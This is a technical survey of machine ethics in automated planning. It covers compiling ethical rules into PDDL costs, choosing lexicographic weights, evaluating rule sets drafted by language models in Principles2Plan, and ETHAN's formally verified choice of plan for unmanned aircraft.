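The compilation adds two actions for each soft goal, plus `end`. The hospital problem grows from seven operators to 14, and the plan with the fine grows from four actions to eight. The planner could also settle the soft goals in any order, so three soft goals would give every plan six equivalent endings, and ten would give more than 3.6 million. Keyder and Geffner allow only one order by making each collect or forgo action depend on the one before it.

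The last few actions of a plan list its ethical features, so a program that explains the plan to a passenger can read the moral reasons from them. Keyder and Geffner had no reason to discuss this use.

### From PDDL-Ethical to Fast Downward

A designer who had to add these fluents and actions by hand would soon make mistakes. *A preference-based approach to machine ethics for automated planning* (Jedwabny, 2022) provides PDDL-Ethical, which lets the designer write ethical rules directly and leave the rewriting to a program. Zhong and colleagues use this method in Principles2Plan, which translates PDDL-Ethical code into plain PDDL with action costs and passes the result to Fast Downward. It also runs the planner on the original files and displays the two plans side by side, so the user can see whether the rules changed the plan.

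Zhong and colleagues do not describe the individual steps of the translation. The collect-or-forgo construction would be enough to produce a file of the kind they describe. For the emergency rule, the operator for the side road would keep its conditional effect and get `normal-mode` as an extra precondition, which `end` makes false. Two new actions would replace the soft goal:

```
(:action collect-no-delay
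  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (end-mode) (not (gravely-delayed))
                     (not (delay-settled)))
  :effect (delay-settled))

(:action forgo-no-delay
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (end-mode) (gravely-delayed)
                     (not (delay-settled)))
  :effect (and (delay-settled) (increase (total-cost) 8)))
```

The goal would then require `delay-settled` as well as arrival at the hospital.

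A translator could also skip the soft goals and add a cost for an ethical fault when it occurs. Presenting identity B would then cost 4. Taking the side road is harder to encode because it should cost 8 in an emergency and nothing otherwise, and in plain PDDL with fixed action costs an operator costs the same in every state. The translator would have to split it into two operators, one possible only in an emergency and the other only on an ordinary trip. If several independent conditions affected the same operator, each could double the number of copies.

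This direct method cannot handle every rule. A rule about the final state has no single action to which a cost can be attached, and good features would need negative costs, which Keyder and Geffner's model does not allow. Instead, the compilation has to add a cost when a good feature is absent, as it does for "prompt" in the table above.

### Choosing the weights

Both methods turn ranks into numbers, and the choice of numbers can reverse the result. Suppose plan A has one bad feature of level 3, and plan B has four bad features of level 1. If each feature's weight is simply its level, plan A has a total weight of 3 and plan B has a total weight of 4. The planner minimizes the total, so it selects A, even though the designer marked A's one bad feature as more serious than any in B.

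With weights of 1, 5 and 25, plan A has a total penalty of 25 and plan B still has 4, so the planner prefers B. These weights enforce a lexicographic ordering as long as no plan has more than four faults at any level. If plan B had thirty minor faults, its penalty would be 30 and the planner would again prefer A.

The general condition follows from the worst case. Let *w*ⱼ be the weight of level *j* and *n*ⱼ the largest number of faults that any plan can have at that level. Take two plans that tie on every level above *k*, and suppose the better plan has one fault fewer at level *k*. In the worst case, it also has every possible fault at the lower levels while the other plan has none. The better plan must still be cheaper, so the weight of level *k* has to exceed everything that the lower levels can add up to:

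*w*ₖ > *n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + … + *n*ₖ₋₁*w*ₖ₋₁

If this holds for every level, the cheapest plan is always the lexicographically best one. Starting from *w*₁ = 1, the smallest whole numbers that satisfy it are:

*w*ₖ = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) … (*n*ₖ₋₁ + 1)

If each level has at most four faults, the weights for five levels are 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. These are the place values of digits in base 5. Written in that base, plan A's cost is 100 and plan B's is 004, and the two are compared from the leftmost digit. Good features need no separate treatment because the compilation has already turned a missing good feature into a fault.

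Smaller weights sometimes produce the right order by luck. In the hospital dilemma, weights of 3, 2 and 1 also put the side road first, the fine second and the lie last. But if the side road also had a toll, a plan that took it and accepted a fine would have a total weight of 2 + 1 = 3, the same as the highway with the lie. The two plans should not tie, because the ranking puts dishonesty above everything else.

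When each feature counts only once, *n*ⱼ is the number of features at level *j*, which the designer can count from the rules. When every occurrence counts, *n*ⱼ depends on how often a plan can repeat an action. An optimal plan never has to revisit a state, so the number of reachable states gives a limit, but in most problems that number is enormous and makes the weights unmanageably large. With five levels and up to 999 faults at each, the top weight is a trillion, but a planner that stores costs as 32-bit integers can only represent values up to about two billion.

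Someone who believes that enough small wrongs can outweigh a larger one may prefer a sum to a lexicographic ordering, but there is still no reason to use the levels as weights. The levels only rank the features, and the labels 1, 2 and 10 would express the same order as 1, 2 and 3. With the new labels, plan A has a sum of 10 and plan B is preferred.

Zhong and colleagues do not state the formula that Principles2Plan uses to convert significance levels into costs. A user who gives honesty a 5 and courtesy a 1 would need it to know whether the planner might lie once to avoid being discourteous six times.

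### What compilation can distort

Soft-goal penalties and action costs can lead to different plans even when the rules and ranks are the same. A soft-goal penalty depends only on whether a feature is present at the end, while an operator's cost applies each time the vehicle uses that operator. Soft goals therefore reproduce the mistake on the highway with three tolls. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, three lies carry a penalty of 4, while one lie and two fines carry a penalty of 6. With direct costs of 8 for each lie and 2 for each fine, which satisfy the condition on weights for three tolls, three lies cost 24, while one lie and two fines cost 12.

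A system that compiles ethical rules into action costs may therefore count each fault once, if the costs belong to forgo actions, or count every occurrence, if they belong to the vehicle's own actions. A designer who wants to count repeated lies with soft goals can add separate fluents for the first, second and third lie, but this makes the planning problem larger.

For many problems, it would be best to combine direct penalties for bad features with the collect-or-forgo construction for good ones. Every lie would then count against a plan, but repeating courtesies at the toll would not improve its score.

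The planner also adds ethical penalties and ordinary costs into one total. Suppose an engineer includes driving times in the hospital problem, with 30 minutes for the side road and 12 for the highway, and adds 1 for each minute. With the weights 4, 2 and 1, the side road totals 31, the highway with the fine 14 and the highway with the lie 16. The side road drops from first place to last, although the ethical rules have not changed. If the toll accepted only identity B, the vehicle would lie to save 18 minutes.

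Keyder and Geffner's model is meant to work this way, since it was built for problems in which a goal may not be worth the effort of reaching it. A designer who does not want to accept dishonesty for a shorter drive has to rank driving time below every ethical level. The times differ by at most 18 minutes, so multiplying the ethical weights by 19 is enough. The three plans then score 49, 50 and 88, and the side road, with the lowest score, wins by one point. The multiplier has to grow with the longest possible delay, so anyone who adds a slower road to the map may have to revise the ethical weights.

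Finally, Keyder and Geffner prove the equivalence for the best plans. The compiled problem still contains the plan with the lie, so a planner that stops at the first plan it finds may return it. Fast Downward guarantees a lowest-cost plan only with some search settings, and Zhong and colleagues do not specify which settings they use. A partial guarantee may not help much. With the hospital costs of 1, 2 and 4, a guarantee of at most twice the lowest cost rules out the lie but allows the fine.

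Keyder and Geffner discuss other researchers' finding that a planner designed for soft goals did better than a cost-based planner on compiled problems. Keyder and Geffner attribute this partly to the cost-based planner's poor estimates of remaining cost, which led it to plans that forgo every soft goal. In an ethical problem, such a plan would be a valid solution even though it had all the bad features and none of the good ones.

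A planner can penalize a plan for a fault the plan does not have. When a soft goal is a combination of conditions, the compilation adds zero-cost actions that confirm that the combination holds. An optimal plan always uses these actions, but a planner that does not guarantee optimal plans may skip them and add the penalty even though the combination holds. An explanation based on the last few actions would then wrongly attribute a fault to the vehicle.

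### Run time and problem size

There is little published evidence on how well compiled ethical rules perform. Zhong and colleagues don't report run times or problem sizes for Principles2Plan, and the abstract of the 2021 paper mentions no measurements. The best evidence comes from Keyder and Geffner's experiments with general planning benchmarks, such as elevator scheduling and transport.

They first tested planners that guarantee the best plan, on 180 problems with soft goals from the 2008 International Planning Competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory per problem. The most successful planner with built-in support for soft goals solved 71 problems, while the most successful cost-based planner solved 78 after compilation. Compilation made a large difference to one family of planners, whose version for soft goals solved 49 problems, but it made little difference to others.

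In a comparison of planners without such a guarantee on 110 problems, the cost-based planner LAMA found the best plan, or tied for it, in 97 according to the results table (98 according to the text). The best planner with built-in soft goals did so in 34.

These results are good evidence that compilation loses little or no performance compared with a specialised planner. They are less encouraging about guarantees, since the best planner that offered one failed on more than half of the problems. Planners and computers have improved since then, but ethical rules may be harder to handle than these benchmarks, because the experiments did not include large lexicographic weights or extra fluents that record what happened during the plan. To find out, someone would have to measure run times on the same problems with and without the ethical rules.

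### Ethical rules and general preferences

Researchers were writing preferences about plans long before they wrote ethical rules for planners. *Specifying and computing preferred plans* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2011) presents LPP, a logical language for writing such preferences. In the paper's running example, Claire is tired and hungry and wants to end up at home with a full stomach. She can cook, order food or go to a restaurant, and she has preferences about all three.

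LPP formulas can refer to the initial state, the final state or the actions along the way, and they can combine these with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One of Claire's preferences is that she should never drive while it is snowing. This has the same structure as an ethical rule with an operator as its trigger and a fluent as its condition. The emergency rule takes nearly the same form:

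always(¬(emergency ∧ occ(go(house, sideroute))))

Here occ means that the action occurs. LPP can also combine preferences lexicographically, so one formula covers the original three rules together with their ranking:

lex(always(¬occ(present_toll_id(B))), ¬final(has_fine), final(took_highway))

LPP is more expressive than ethical rules in some respects. It can express the order of events, such as a promise and its later breach, without an extra fluent to record the promise. It also allows degrees of satisfaction. For example, Claire gives spaghetti a value of 0, pizza 0.4 and crêpes 0.5, where 0 is ideal, so she strongly prefers spaghetti and cares little about the difference between the other two. A designer could grade honesty, silence and lying in the same way.

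Bienvenu and colleagues built PPLAN, a planner for LPP that can guarantee the best plan. They also note that other planners can handle such preferences, in some cases through compilation, and that LPP can describe norms for reasoning about obligations.

If ethical rules compile into soft goals, and soft goals compile into action costs, then ethical rules add no expressive power to ordinary planning with costs. The names of ethical features also have no effect on the search, so a designer could rename "dishonest" to "blue" and get the same plan.

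The advantage of ethical rules is that they are easier for people to write and read. In LPP, the formula for honesty has to mention every way of being dishonest, so a designer who thinks of another has to find and extend that formula. With ethical rules, the designer adds a rule that attaches "dishonest", and the feature's existing rank applies. People can also check each rule separately without knowing temporal logic. This makes it easier for one person, or a language model, to draft the rules and for somebody else to decide how much each feature matters.

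## Ethical rules drafted by language models

Someone has to write ethical rules before a program can compile them. The four rules for the hospital dilemma are only a few lines long, but they cover one vehicle on one kind of trip, and a robot in a care home would need different ones. Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2026), in *Generation of Ethical Rules Using Large Language Models*, propose having a language model draft the rules from high-level principles such as privacy and beneficence, the duty to do good. To their knowledge, nobody had automated this step before. Their prototype, Principles2Plan, adds an interface where a person can correct the draft.

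### Why rule sets are hard to complete

*Computational Machine Ethics*, by the same research group, gives an overview of the difficulties. A machine may encounter an endless variety of situations, what is right can depend on context, and people from different cultures disagree about it. When rules conflict, there may be no single correct answer.

Even the small hospital model has a lot of room for omissions. With `emergency` included, it has one fluent with five values and five fluents that are true or false. A rule's condition can require a particular value of each fluent or ignore it, which gives 6 × 3⁵ = 1,458 possible conditions. Each can be combined with nine triggers (the seven operators, `every` and `final`), so there are 13,122 possible activation conditions, and every additional true-or-false fluent triples that number. Most of these have no moral importance and many can never occur,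 but the designer has to find the few that matter.

A missing rule can also make a harmful plan rank above a harmless one. Suppose the map includes a footpath that lets the vehicle drive around the toll barrier and onto the highway. The three original rules don't mention footpaths, so this plan gets the good feature "prompt" and no bad features. The planner therefore chooses it over the side road, which has no features. Because the planner looks for the plan with the best features, it tends to choose plans whose harms the designer forgot to list.

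Researchers have tried having machines infer ethical behaviour from data instead of writing rules in advance. Zhong and colleagues note that such systems are more flexible but harder to interpret. Systems that combine the two approaches usually still require people to encode many rules or examples by hand. *Towards Practical Ethics for AI* proposes deriving practical rules from experience with particular situations and illustrates this with medical case studies.

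A language model can draft rules for a situation that hasn't come up before. Its training text covers many ordinary considerations, such as people walking on footpaths, and its output is a list of rules that a person can read and change. Using a language model is therefore a promising way to fill gaps in a rule set, though it can't guarantee that none remain.

### From principles to action costs

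In the pipeline, a language model first writes rules in ordinary language, each with one or more ethical features, and then translates them into PDDL-Ethical code. A conventional program compiles this code into action costs, which an ordinary planner uses to find a plan.

Writing the rules requires interpretation as well as translation. Zhong and colleagues compare their work with a system by Favier and colleagues (2025), in which a language model encodes a user's constraints in PDDL. Users of that system already know what the plan should avoid, such as driving through the toll, whereas a user who enters "beneficence" relies on the language model to work out what it requires on this trip.

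*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), which evaluates language models as moral assistants, includes a prompt for a similar task. The model must reason step by step from a moral value to a precept for a given scenario, and point out when the value is irrelevant. The last instruction would also be useful in ethical planning, because a user may enter a principle that is irrelevant to the problem. But the precepts must be general and mention no specific participants, whereas a planner needs rules that refer to the operators and fluents of a particular planning model.

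Suppose a user enters beneficence and privacy for the hospital trip. The following rules are an invented example of what a language model might reasonably draft:

| Principle | Rule in words | Rule for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | In an emergency, taking the side road gravely delays the patient. | ⟨{emergency = true}, go(house, sideroute), {gravely delayed}⟩ |
| Privacy | Presenting the vehicle's own identity reveals who is going to the hospital. | ⟨∅, present_toll_id(A), {exposes passengers}⟩ |

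Both rules are sensible, but together they make the vehicle lie. In an emergency, the side road has the grave delay and the highway with the fine exposes the passengers. The highway with the lie has neither bad feature, so it is the best plan however the user ranks them. Neither principle is about lying, so neither produces a rule against it. If the user adds honesty to the list, the vehicle accepts the fine in an emergency, provided the user ranks exposing the passengers as less serious than both dishonesty and the grave delay. The user therefore needs a complete list of principles as well as a complete set of rules for each one.

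Some moral ideas do not fit into rules of this form. *Encoding Social Ethical Values in Autonomous Navigation* (2024) asks which ethical approaches cannot easily be translated into software rules and numerical risks. The principle of double effect is one example, since ethical rules cannot represent intentions. If a user entered this principle, a language model would probably still produce rules. These rules could look like any others, so the user might not notice that an essential part of the principle was missing.

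### What the evaluation measured

Zhong, Song and Pagnucco tested the pipeline on nine scenarios in three domains, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open language model from January 2025. The drafted rules had an average Sentence-BERT similarity of 0.82, and code generation succeeded in 82.2% of cases "with minimal manual edits". In their paper on Principles2Plan, they call these results "not exceptional" but promising.

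Sentence-BERT is a neural network that converts a sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that sentences with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Identical sentences score 1, and unrelated ones usually score close to 0. The measure requires reference rules, presumably written by people for the same scenarios. Neither the abstract of the evaluation nor the Principles2Plan paper describes them.

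An average of 0.82 suggests that the drafted rules are about the same things as the reference rules. It does not establish that they are right. Suppose the reference rule is "If there is an emergency, taking the side road gravely delays the patient", and the language model writes "If there is not an emergency, taking the side road gravely delays the patient". The sentences differ by one word and could easily get a high similarity score. But if the planner uses them together with the three original rules and ranks, they produce opposite behaviour:

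| Trip | Best plan with the reference rule | Best plan with the drafted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | side road | highway with fine |
| Emergency | highway with fine | side road |

With the drafted rule, the vehicle accepts a fine to hurry on a leisure trip but takes the slow road when a patient's life is at risk.

A correct rule can also score poorly because of its wording. "Presenting identity B is dishonest" and "The vehicle must not mislead the toll operator about who it is" forbid the same act in this model, but they may be less similar by this measure than the two emergency rules.

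A score of 0.82 is hard to judge without a baseline. Rules about the same scenario share much of their vocabulary, and the pipeline gives them all the same structure, so even rules with different meanings will resemble each other. The researchers could measure this by comparing the reference rules within a scenario to each other, such as the rule about lying and the rule about fines. If those also scored around 0.8, the result would be little evidence of the draft's quality. An average over the drafted rules would also miss omissions, since leaving out a rule does not lower the scores of the others.

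For code, success most likely means that the rule compiler accepted it, perhaps after a person made small corrections, so the rate without human help may be lower. The smallest number of attempts that can produce a rate of 82.2% is 45, with 37 successes, which would fit five attempts at each of the nine scenarios. If there were 45 independent attempts, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 69% to 91%. Repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty would be greater.

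Code can also be valid and still encode the wrong rule. For example, a condition on `emergency` compiles whether it requires the value to be true or false.

Neither measure covers the plans that the rules are meant to guide. A more informative test would run the planner with the drafted rules and again with the reference rules, from several starting situations, and count how often the plans match. The emergency rule with the extra "not" would fail in both situations in the table above, however similar its wording is to the reference rule.

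Researchers could also compare the results with people's moral judgements. *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (2023) does something close to this. A language model extracts morally relevant features from a description, and a separate cognitive model uses them to predict how people will judge the case. This tests whether the features help predict judgements, which textual similarity cannot show.

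Agreement with people is a limited test, however. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They warn that existing evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgements in carefully selected scenarios, which may not adequately test the moral reasoning that models need in real use. A good test of ethical rules should therefore include situations that the writers of the reference rules did not have in mind.

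A limited search found no later evaluation of the pipeline with newer models. The much stronger models released since January 2025 would probably produce valid code more often. They might also draft better rules, but that is harder to predict, and repeating the similarity test would not show whether they did.

### Principles2Plan, page by page

Principles2Plan appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a major artificial intelligence conference, in March 2026. It puts the pipeline into four web pages, and a person can check each one for errors.

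On the input page, the user uploads the two PDDL files that define the planning problem, describes the initial state and any assumptions, enters the principles, and selects a language model. The page also offers ready-made examples about autonomous vehicles, elderly care, and firefighting and rescue.

The user can preview the files here and check them against the description. PDDL treats as false any fact that the initial state does not list. If the user writes that the passenger is critically ill but the file does not list `emergency`, the language model may draft a good emergency rule that never fires.

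If the planning model is too coarse, the user can't fix it by writing better rules. If the PDDL files had a single operator for presenting an identity, without specifying which identity, no rule could distinguish the lie from the fine.

The **rule editor** shows the drafted rules in ordinary language. Zhong and colleagues expect some of them to be inconsistent or imperfect, so users can add, change and remove rules. The language model explains why it generated each rule. The editor also highlights which features are good and which are bad, and the user gives each feature a significance level from 1 to 5.

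This page is the best place to catch a rule that is morally wrong, such as one that treats a false identity as a good way to protect privacy. A careful reader should also spot the extra "not" in the emergency rule. Missing rules are much harder to catch, because the user sees only the rules that the language model wrote and has to think of the others. The explanations do not help, since they cover only the rules on the page. They may even make a bad rule more convincing, because a language model can write a fluent justification for it.

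Choosing significance levels is similarly difficult. Users rate features before they see any plans, so they may not realise what a rating implies. Suppose a user gives both "gravely delayed" and "dishonest" a level of 5 because both seem very serious. If the toll accepts only identity B, taking the side road and lying tie at the top level in an emergency. A minor feature such as "prompt" then determines whether the vehicle lies, which the user never intended. With only five levels, a user with six features must give at least two of them the same level.

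The code editor displays the PDDL-Ethical code next to the rules in ordinary language. By comparing the two, a user can find a lost condition, a wrong operator or a reversed value, but not a mistake in the original rule, because a faithful translation repeats it. The user also has to know what each fluent means in the uploaded files. A rule about "taking the highway" could refer to the operator for entering the highway or to the fluent `took_highway`, and the two differ if the vehicle had been on the highway before the trip began.

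The output page shows the plan with the ethical rules next to the plan that the same planner finds without them, so the user can see at once whether the rules made a difference. Without the rules, the hospital vehicle takes the side road in an emergency because that plan has the fewest actions. When the rules work properly, it takes the highway with the fine.

Identical plans are harder to interpret. On an ordinary trip, the vehicle takes the side road with or without the rules, and the page would look the same if none of the rules fired. The emergency rule with the extra "not" also leads to two identical plans in an emergency, so the user has to realise that they should differ. Each comparison starts from a single initial state, so it can't show how the rules would behave in others. A user who wants to know whether the vehicle responds properly to emergencies should run the planner at least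 twice, changing only the value of `emergency`.

### Who can check the rules

Zhong and colleagues designed the system for experts in ethically sensitive fields, researchers in AI ethics and robotics, and anyone else interested in the subject. They assume that users understand the basics of automated planning and are familiar with PDDL and PDDL-Ethical. They acknowledge that the intended users are unlikely to have this technical knowledge, and plan to reduce the need for it in future work. They also plan to let users refine rules in dialogue with the language model.

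They report no study with users, and the same limited search found none by anyone else, so there is no known evidence about how many errors people catch on each page, or whether correcting a draft takes less work than writing rules from scratch. Zhong and colleagues concede that the prototype may require more human intervention in its current form. A useful study would give the same planning problems to two groups, one with the language model's drafts and one without, and compare how long they took and how their rules performed in new situations.

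Until the code is easier to read, two people may have to share the checking. In a care home, a nurse could judge whether a robot should remind a resident about medication in front of visitors, and an engineer could check that the code matches the nurse's rule. Both could still miss a mistake. Suppose the nurse decides against such reminders, and the code uses a fluent called `visitor_present` that is true whenever a visitor is anywhere in the building. The robot would then withhold the reminder from a resident who is alone. They would find the mistake only if the nurse asked what the fluent meant or they tested the rule with a visitor in another room.

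## Plans labelled with the principles they violate

An agent can rank plans by their ethical labels without having any rules for when a label applies. In the ETHAN system, a planner proposes several plans and lists the ethical principles each one risks violating, such as "do not harm people". The agent takes these lists as given and carries out the least bad plan. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, formally verified that the agent selects the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs", but their proof does not check whether the lists are correct.

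The researchers built ETHAN for unmanned aircraft in emergencies. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper on the system by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, explains that people expect a human pilot to break the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for aircraft, if a life depends on it. A regulator certifying an unmanned aircraft therefore needs some evidence that it will do the same.

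### How the agent gets its candidates

ETHAN is a language for programming belief-desire-intention agents, which act on explicitly stored beliefs and goals. A programmer gives the agent a library of plans for ordinary operation. Dennis and colleagues assume that these plans are ethical because separate verification has already shown that they follow the Rules of the Air. Ethical reasoning starts only when the agent has no plan for its goal or its plans have failed. The agent then requests new plans from an external planner.

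The request contains the goal and the applicable ethical principles, so that the planner can note possible violations. It does not include the ranking of these principles. The researchers considered sending the ranking so that the planner could return the single best plan, but they preferred to keep the aircraft's ethical policy private.

### Principles, policies and contexts

Dennis's *Specifying Agent Ethics* repeats the 2016 definitions. An ethical principle has the form *E*φ, where φ is a logical statement such as "no person comes to harm". It means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false.

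An ethical policy is a pair ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, a finite set of principles and an ordering of them that may contain ties. The direction of the ordering is easy to misread, because a "greater" principle is one that is less serious to violate. The example for aircraft is:

do not damage property > do not damage self > do not harm animals > do not harm people

Harming people is therefore the worst violation. Every policy also includes a principle *E*φ₀ that no plan can violate. It comes above all the others, so violating any principle is worse than violating none.

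Whether a manoeuvre violates a principle depends on the context. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground and be harmless when it is in the air. In the earlier paper, each phase of flight is a context, and the designer writes a separate policy for each. An entry *E*(*c*, φ, *i*) gives the context *c*, the concern φ and a rank *i*, with higher numbers for worse violations. The aircraft is always in exactly one context, and the designer has to know all the contexts beforehand.

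### The rule for comparing two plans

Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the sets of principles that plans *p*₁ and *p*₂ violate. In the earlier paper, *p*₁ is more ethical than *p*₂ if either of these conditions holds:

- *S*₂ contains a violation with a higher rank than anything in *S*₁.
- At some rank *i*, *S*₁ has fewer violations than *S*₂, and every violation in *S*₁ above that rank has a counterpart of the same rank in *S*₂.

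If neither plan is more ethical than the other, they tie. (The printed version of the first condition compares *S*₂ with itself, which could never succeed, so the wording here corrects an apparent misprint.)

In practice, the agent counts each plan's violations at every rank and compares the counts lexicographically. Ethical rules can also be used to compare plans this way, but this method counts only bad features.

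The agent counts violated principles and ignores the degree of violation. A slight risk of grazing one person and a certain crash into a crowd both count as one violation of "do not collide with people".

Dennis's slides about this work, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, give a slightly different rule. It sets aside the violations that both plans share and compares the worst of the rest. If these are equally bad, the plan with more violations loses. The two rules give the same result when every principle has its own rank, but they can differ when some principles tie. Suppose plan A violates one principle of rank 3 and two of rank 1, while plan B violates a different principle of rank 3 and one of rank 2. Plan A wins under the earlier rule because it violates nothing at rank 2, but B wins under the rule in the slides because it has two violations and A has three.

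### A forced landing

In one of the earlier paper's scenarios, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. The planner returns three plans. The policy ranks colliding with people at 5, damaging critical infrastructure at 4, colliding with objects on the ground at 3, breaking the 500-foot rule on low flying at 2, and damaging the aircraft itself at 1.

| Plan | Violations listed by the planner | Counts (rank 5, 4, 3, 2, 1) |
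|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | infrastructure, objects, low flying, own aircraft | (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Field with people | people, low flying | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Empty public road | infrastructure, low flying | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) |

The field with people is eliminated at rank 5. The other two plans tie at rank 4 because both endanger infrastructure, but only the field with power lines has a violation at rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

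The road and the field with people have two violations each, so a simple count would not separate them. In another scenario, a simple count would choose the wrong plan. The aircraft's brakes fail on a runway while a manned aircraft is crossing ahead. Continuing straight has only one violation, a possible collision with the manned aircraft, but that violation is the worst in the policy. The agent instead turns left, which has two minor violations, damage to its own aircraft and to the runway lights.

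### What the researchers verified

In model checking, software explores every possible run of a program to check whether a given property always holds. The earlier paper applies it to a scenario in which an intruder approaches the aircraft head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn. The aircraft tries this without success, and the planner then offers three alternatives. Turning left breaks the right-turn rule, returning to base risks a collision with the intruder, and an emergency landing risks that collision and two further violations. The agent turns left and, if that fails too, returns to base.

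The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point and let each plan succeed or fail. It confirmed four properties, one for each principle. Together they show that if the agent's plan violates a principle, every plan it has not yet tried violates one at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states of the model and took 21 to 25 seconds.

These properties do not by themselves show that the agent chooses the most ethical plan. In the forced landing, an agent that selected the field with power lines would satisfy the same kind of property even though the road is better, because both alternatives also have a violation of rank 4 or 5. Dennis and colleagues write that further properties of this type can establish that the agent always makes the most ethical choice.

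The slides describe a more general check, in which the researchers gave plans with no content every combination of violations. The agent always selected the least unethical plan. This result does not depend on any particular emergency, but the number of cases grows quickly. With four principles, a plan can have 16 sets of violations, so four plans have 65,536 combinations. This may help explain why verifying four properties took four days, as Nallur (2020) reports in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*.

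Nallur also objects that the method assumes a single foreseen context and only one applicable plan. The objection about foreseen contexts is fair, but in the researchers' own account the agent always chooses among several plans.

### What the proofs take on trust

*Formal Raising* (2026) cites ETHAN as evidence that formal verification can establish that an agent selects the most ethical plan available under a specified policy. The agent can still make a harmful choice if a label is wrong, the set of plans is incomplete or the policy is bad.

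The labels are the weakest part of this approach. The earlier paper uses a small program for each scenario, instead of a real planner, to return fixed plans with fixed labels. If a real planner overlooked a cyclist on the public road, the list for that plan would omit the violation of rank 5, and the aircraft would land on the cyclist. Every verified property would still hold, because the agent would have made the best choice according to its beliefs.

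A proof that the agent obeys its policy would also not reveal a mistake in the policy. The code printed for the brake failure has the ranks in reverse order, with 4 for damaging the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting the manned aircraft. This is presumably a slip, because the text gives the ranks in the correct order and reports a left turn. Under the comparison rule, the printed ranks would send the aircraft straight on towards the manned one, and the proof would still succeed.

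The researchers can catch such errors by checking specific scenarios. They fixed a set of landing sites, varied which ones were available, and confirmed that the aircraft used a public road only when no empty field was available. A similar test of the brake failure would fail immediately if the ranks were reversed. Dennis compares this to the engineering distinction between verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether the specification was the right one. Scenario checks are closer to validation, but they only cover situations that somebody thought of.

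### Checking the labels

Later work by the same group replaces some of the trusted labels with predictions. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studies a robot with a "consequence engine", which simulates what the robot and the people around it will do next. If a person is walking towards a hole, the simulation predicts the fall, so nobody has to label the option by hand. The researchers verified the choice between simulated outcomes and calculated the probability that the person would fall in. The simulation relies on simplified assumptions about how people move.

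Simulation works less well for harms that are not physical. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* points out that simulation is unlikely to be enough to judge how information about a patient spreads among relatives and health workers. The paper therefore proposes a separate "evidential reasoner" for each ethical feature, such as safety or privacy. These programs assess the options, and an arbiter chooses one. Engineers could then test the accuracy of the privacy reasoner without changing the proof about how the arbiter chooses.

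This division of work is sensible and puts the hard part in the right place. But it is a proposal for organising the problem, and the paper says the architecture solves none of the challenges it describes, so someone still has to build a program that recognises a breach of privacy.

### Changing the policy with the context

ETHAN needs a ranking for each context, but its designers did not explain how the agent should get one. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and offer a general mechanism. They define a context specification as a pair ⟨φ, *f*⟩, where the guard φ is a formula that is true in the context and *f* is a function that updates the agent's ethical information. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, applies the updates whose guards are true, and then decides what to do.

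One of their examples is a smart home that decides whether to switch off a light. Having the light off is worth 1 because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 in the evening and 0 at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, switching the light off scores 1 − 10 = −9, so the light stays on. At night the score is 1, so the home switches the light off.

The same mechanism could supply an ETHAN policy. In the hospital dilemma, a guard on `emergency` could move "do not delay a patient" above "do not lie" whenever the vehicle carries someone critically ill, so nobody would have to select the ranking before each trip.

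However, two contexts can apply at once, and their policies may not combine into a single ranking. In the first ETHAN paper's example, one context ranks φ₂ above φ₁ and another ranks φ₃ above φ₁. Neither compares φ₂ with φ₃, so the agent cannot choose between a plan that violates one and a plan that violates the other. The 2021 system, JUNO, avoids open contradictions by requiring that overlapping contexts never assign different values to the same thing. Its designers leave real conflicts between contexts to future work.

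JUNO has no ranking of principles. It applies ethical tests from the work of Lindner and colleagues to one action at a time instead of to whole plans. Researchers proved that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house, whatever sequence of contexts it passes through. This held for both a utilitarian version and a Kantian one, which forbids using people merely as means. If someone edits a context and the property no longer holds, the model checker returns a situation in which the agent fails to evacuate, so the user can see what went wrong.

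A version based on the principle of double effect ruled out evacuation. Dennis explains that the model gave a value of −1 to having the lights on, because they use electricity, and 10 to people being safe. People need the lights to find their way out in the dark, so the lights were a bad means to a good end, which the principle forbids. Each line of the model looks reasonable, so a homeowner could easily have approved all of it. The researchers could not at first agree on how to fix the model, but they now lean towards treating electricity use as a result of the lights being on rather than as a means of escape.

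### Selecting a plan and searching for one

A planner using compiled ethical rules works out a plan's ethical features while it searches for the best plan. In ETHAN, the plans come already labelled, and the system models only the choice between them. The planner that produces these plans has access to the principles, but nothing directs its search towards plans that respect the most important ones.

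The difference matters when the planner returns an incomplete set. Suppose the hospital vehicle is in an emergency, and a grave delay is worse than a lie, which is worse than a fine. If the planner proposes only the side road and the highway with the lie, an ETHAN agent lies. This is the most ethical of the proposed plans, but the agent could have reached the hospital just as fast by accepting the fine. A planner that minimises the cost of compiled rules would find the plan with the fine, because it searches all the plans the operators allow.

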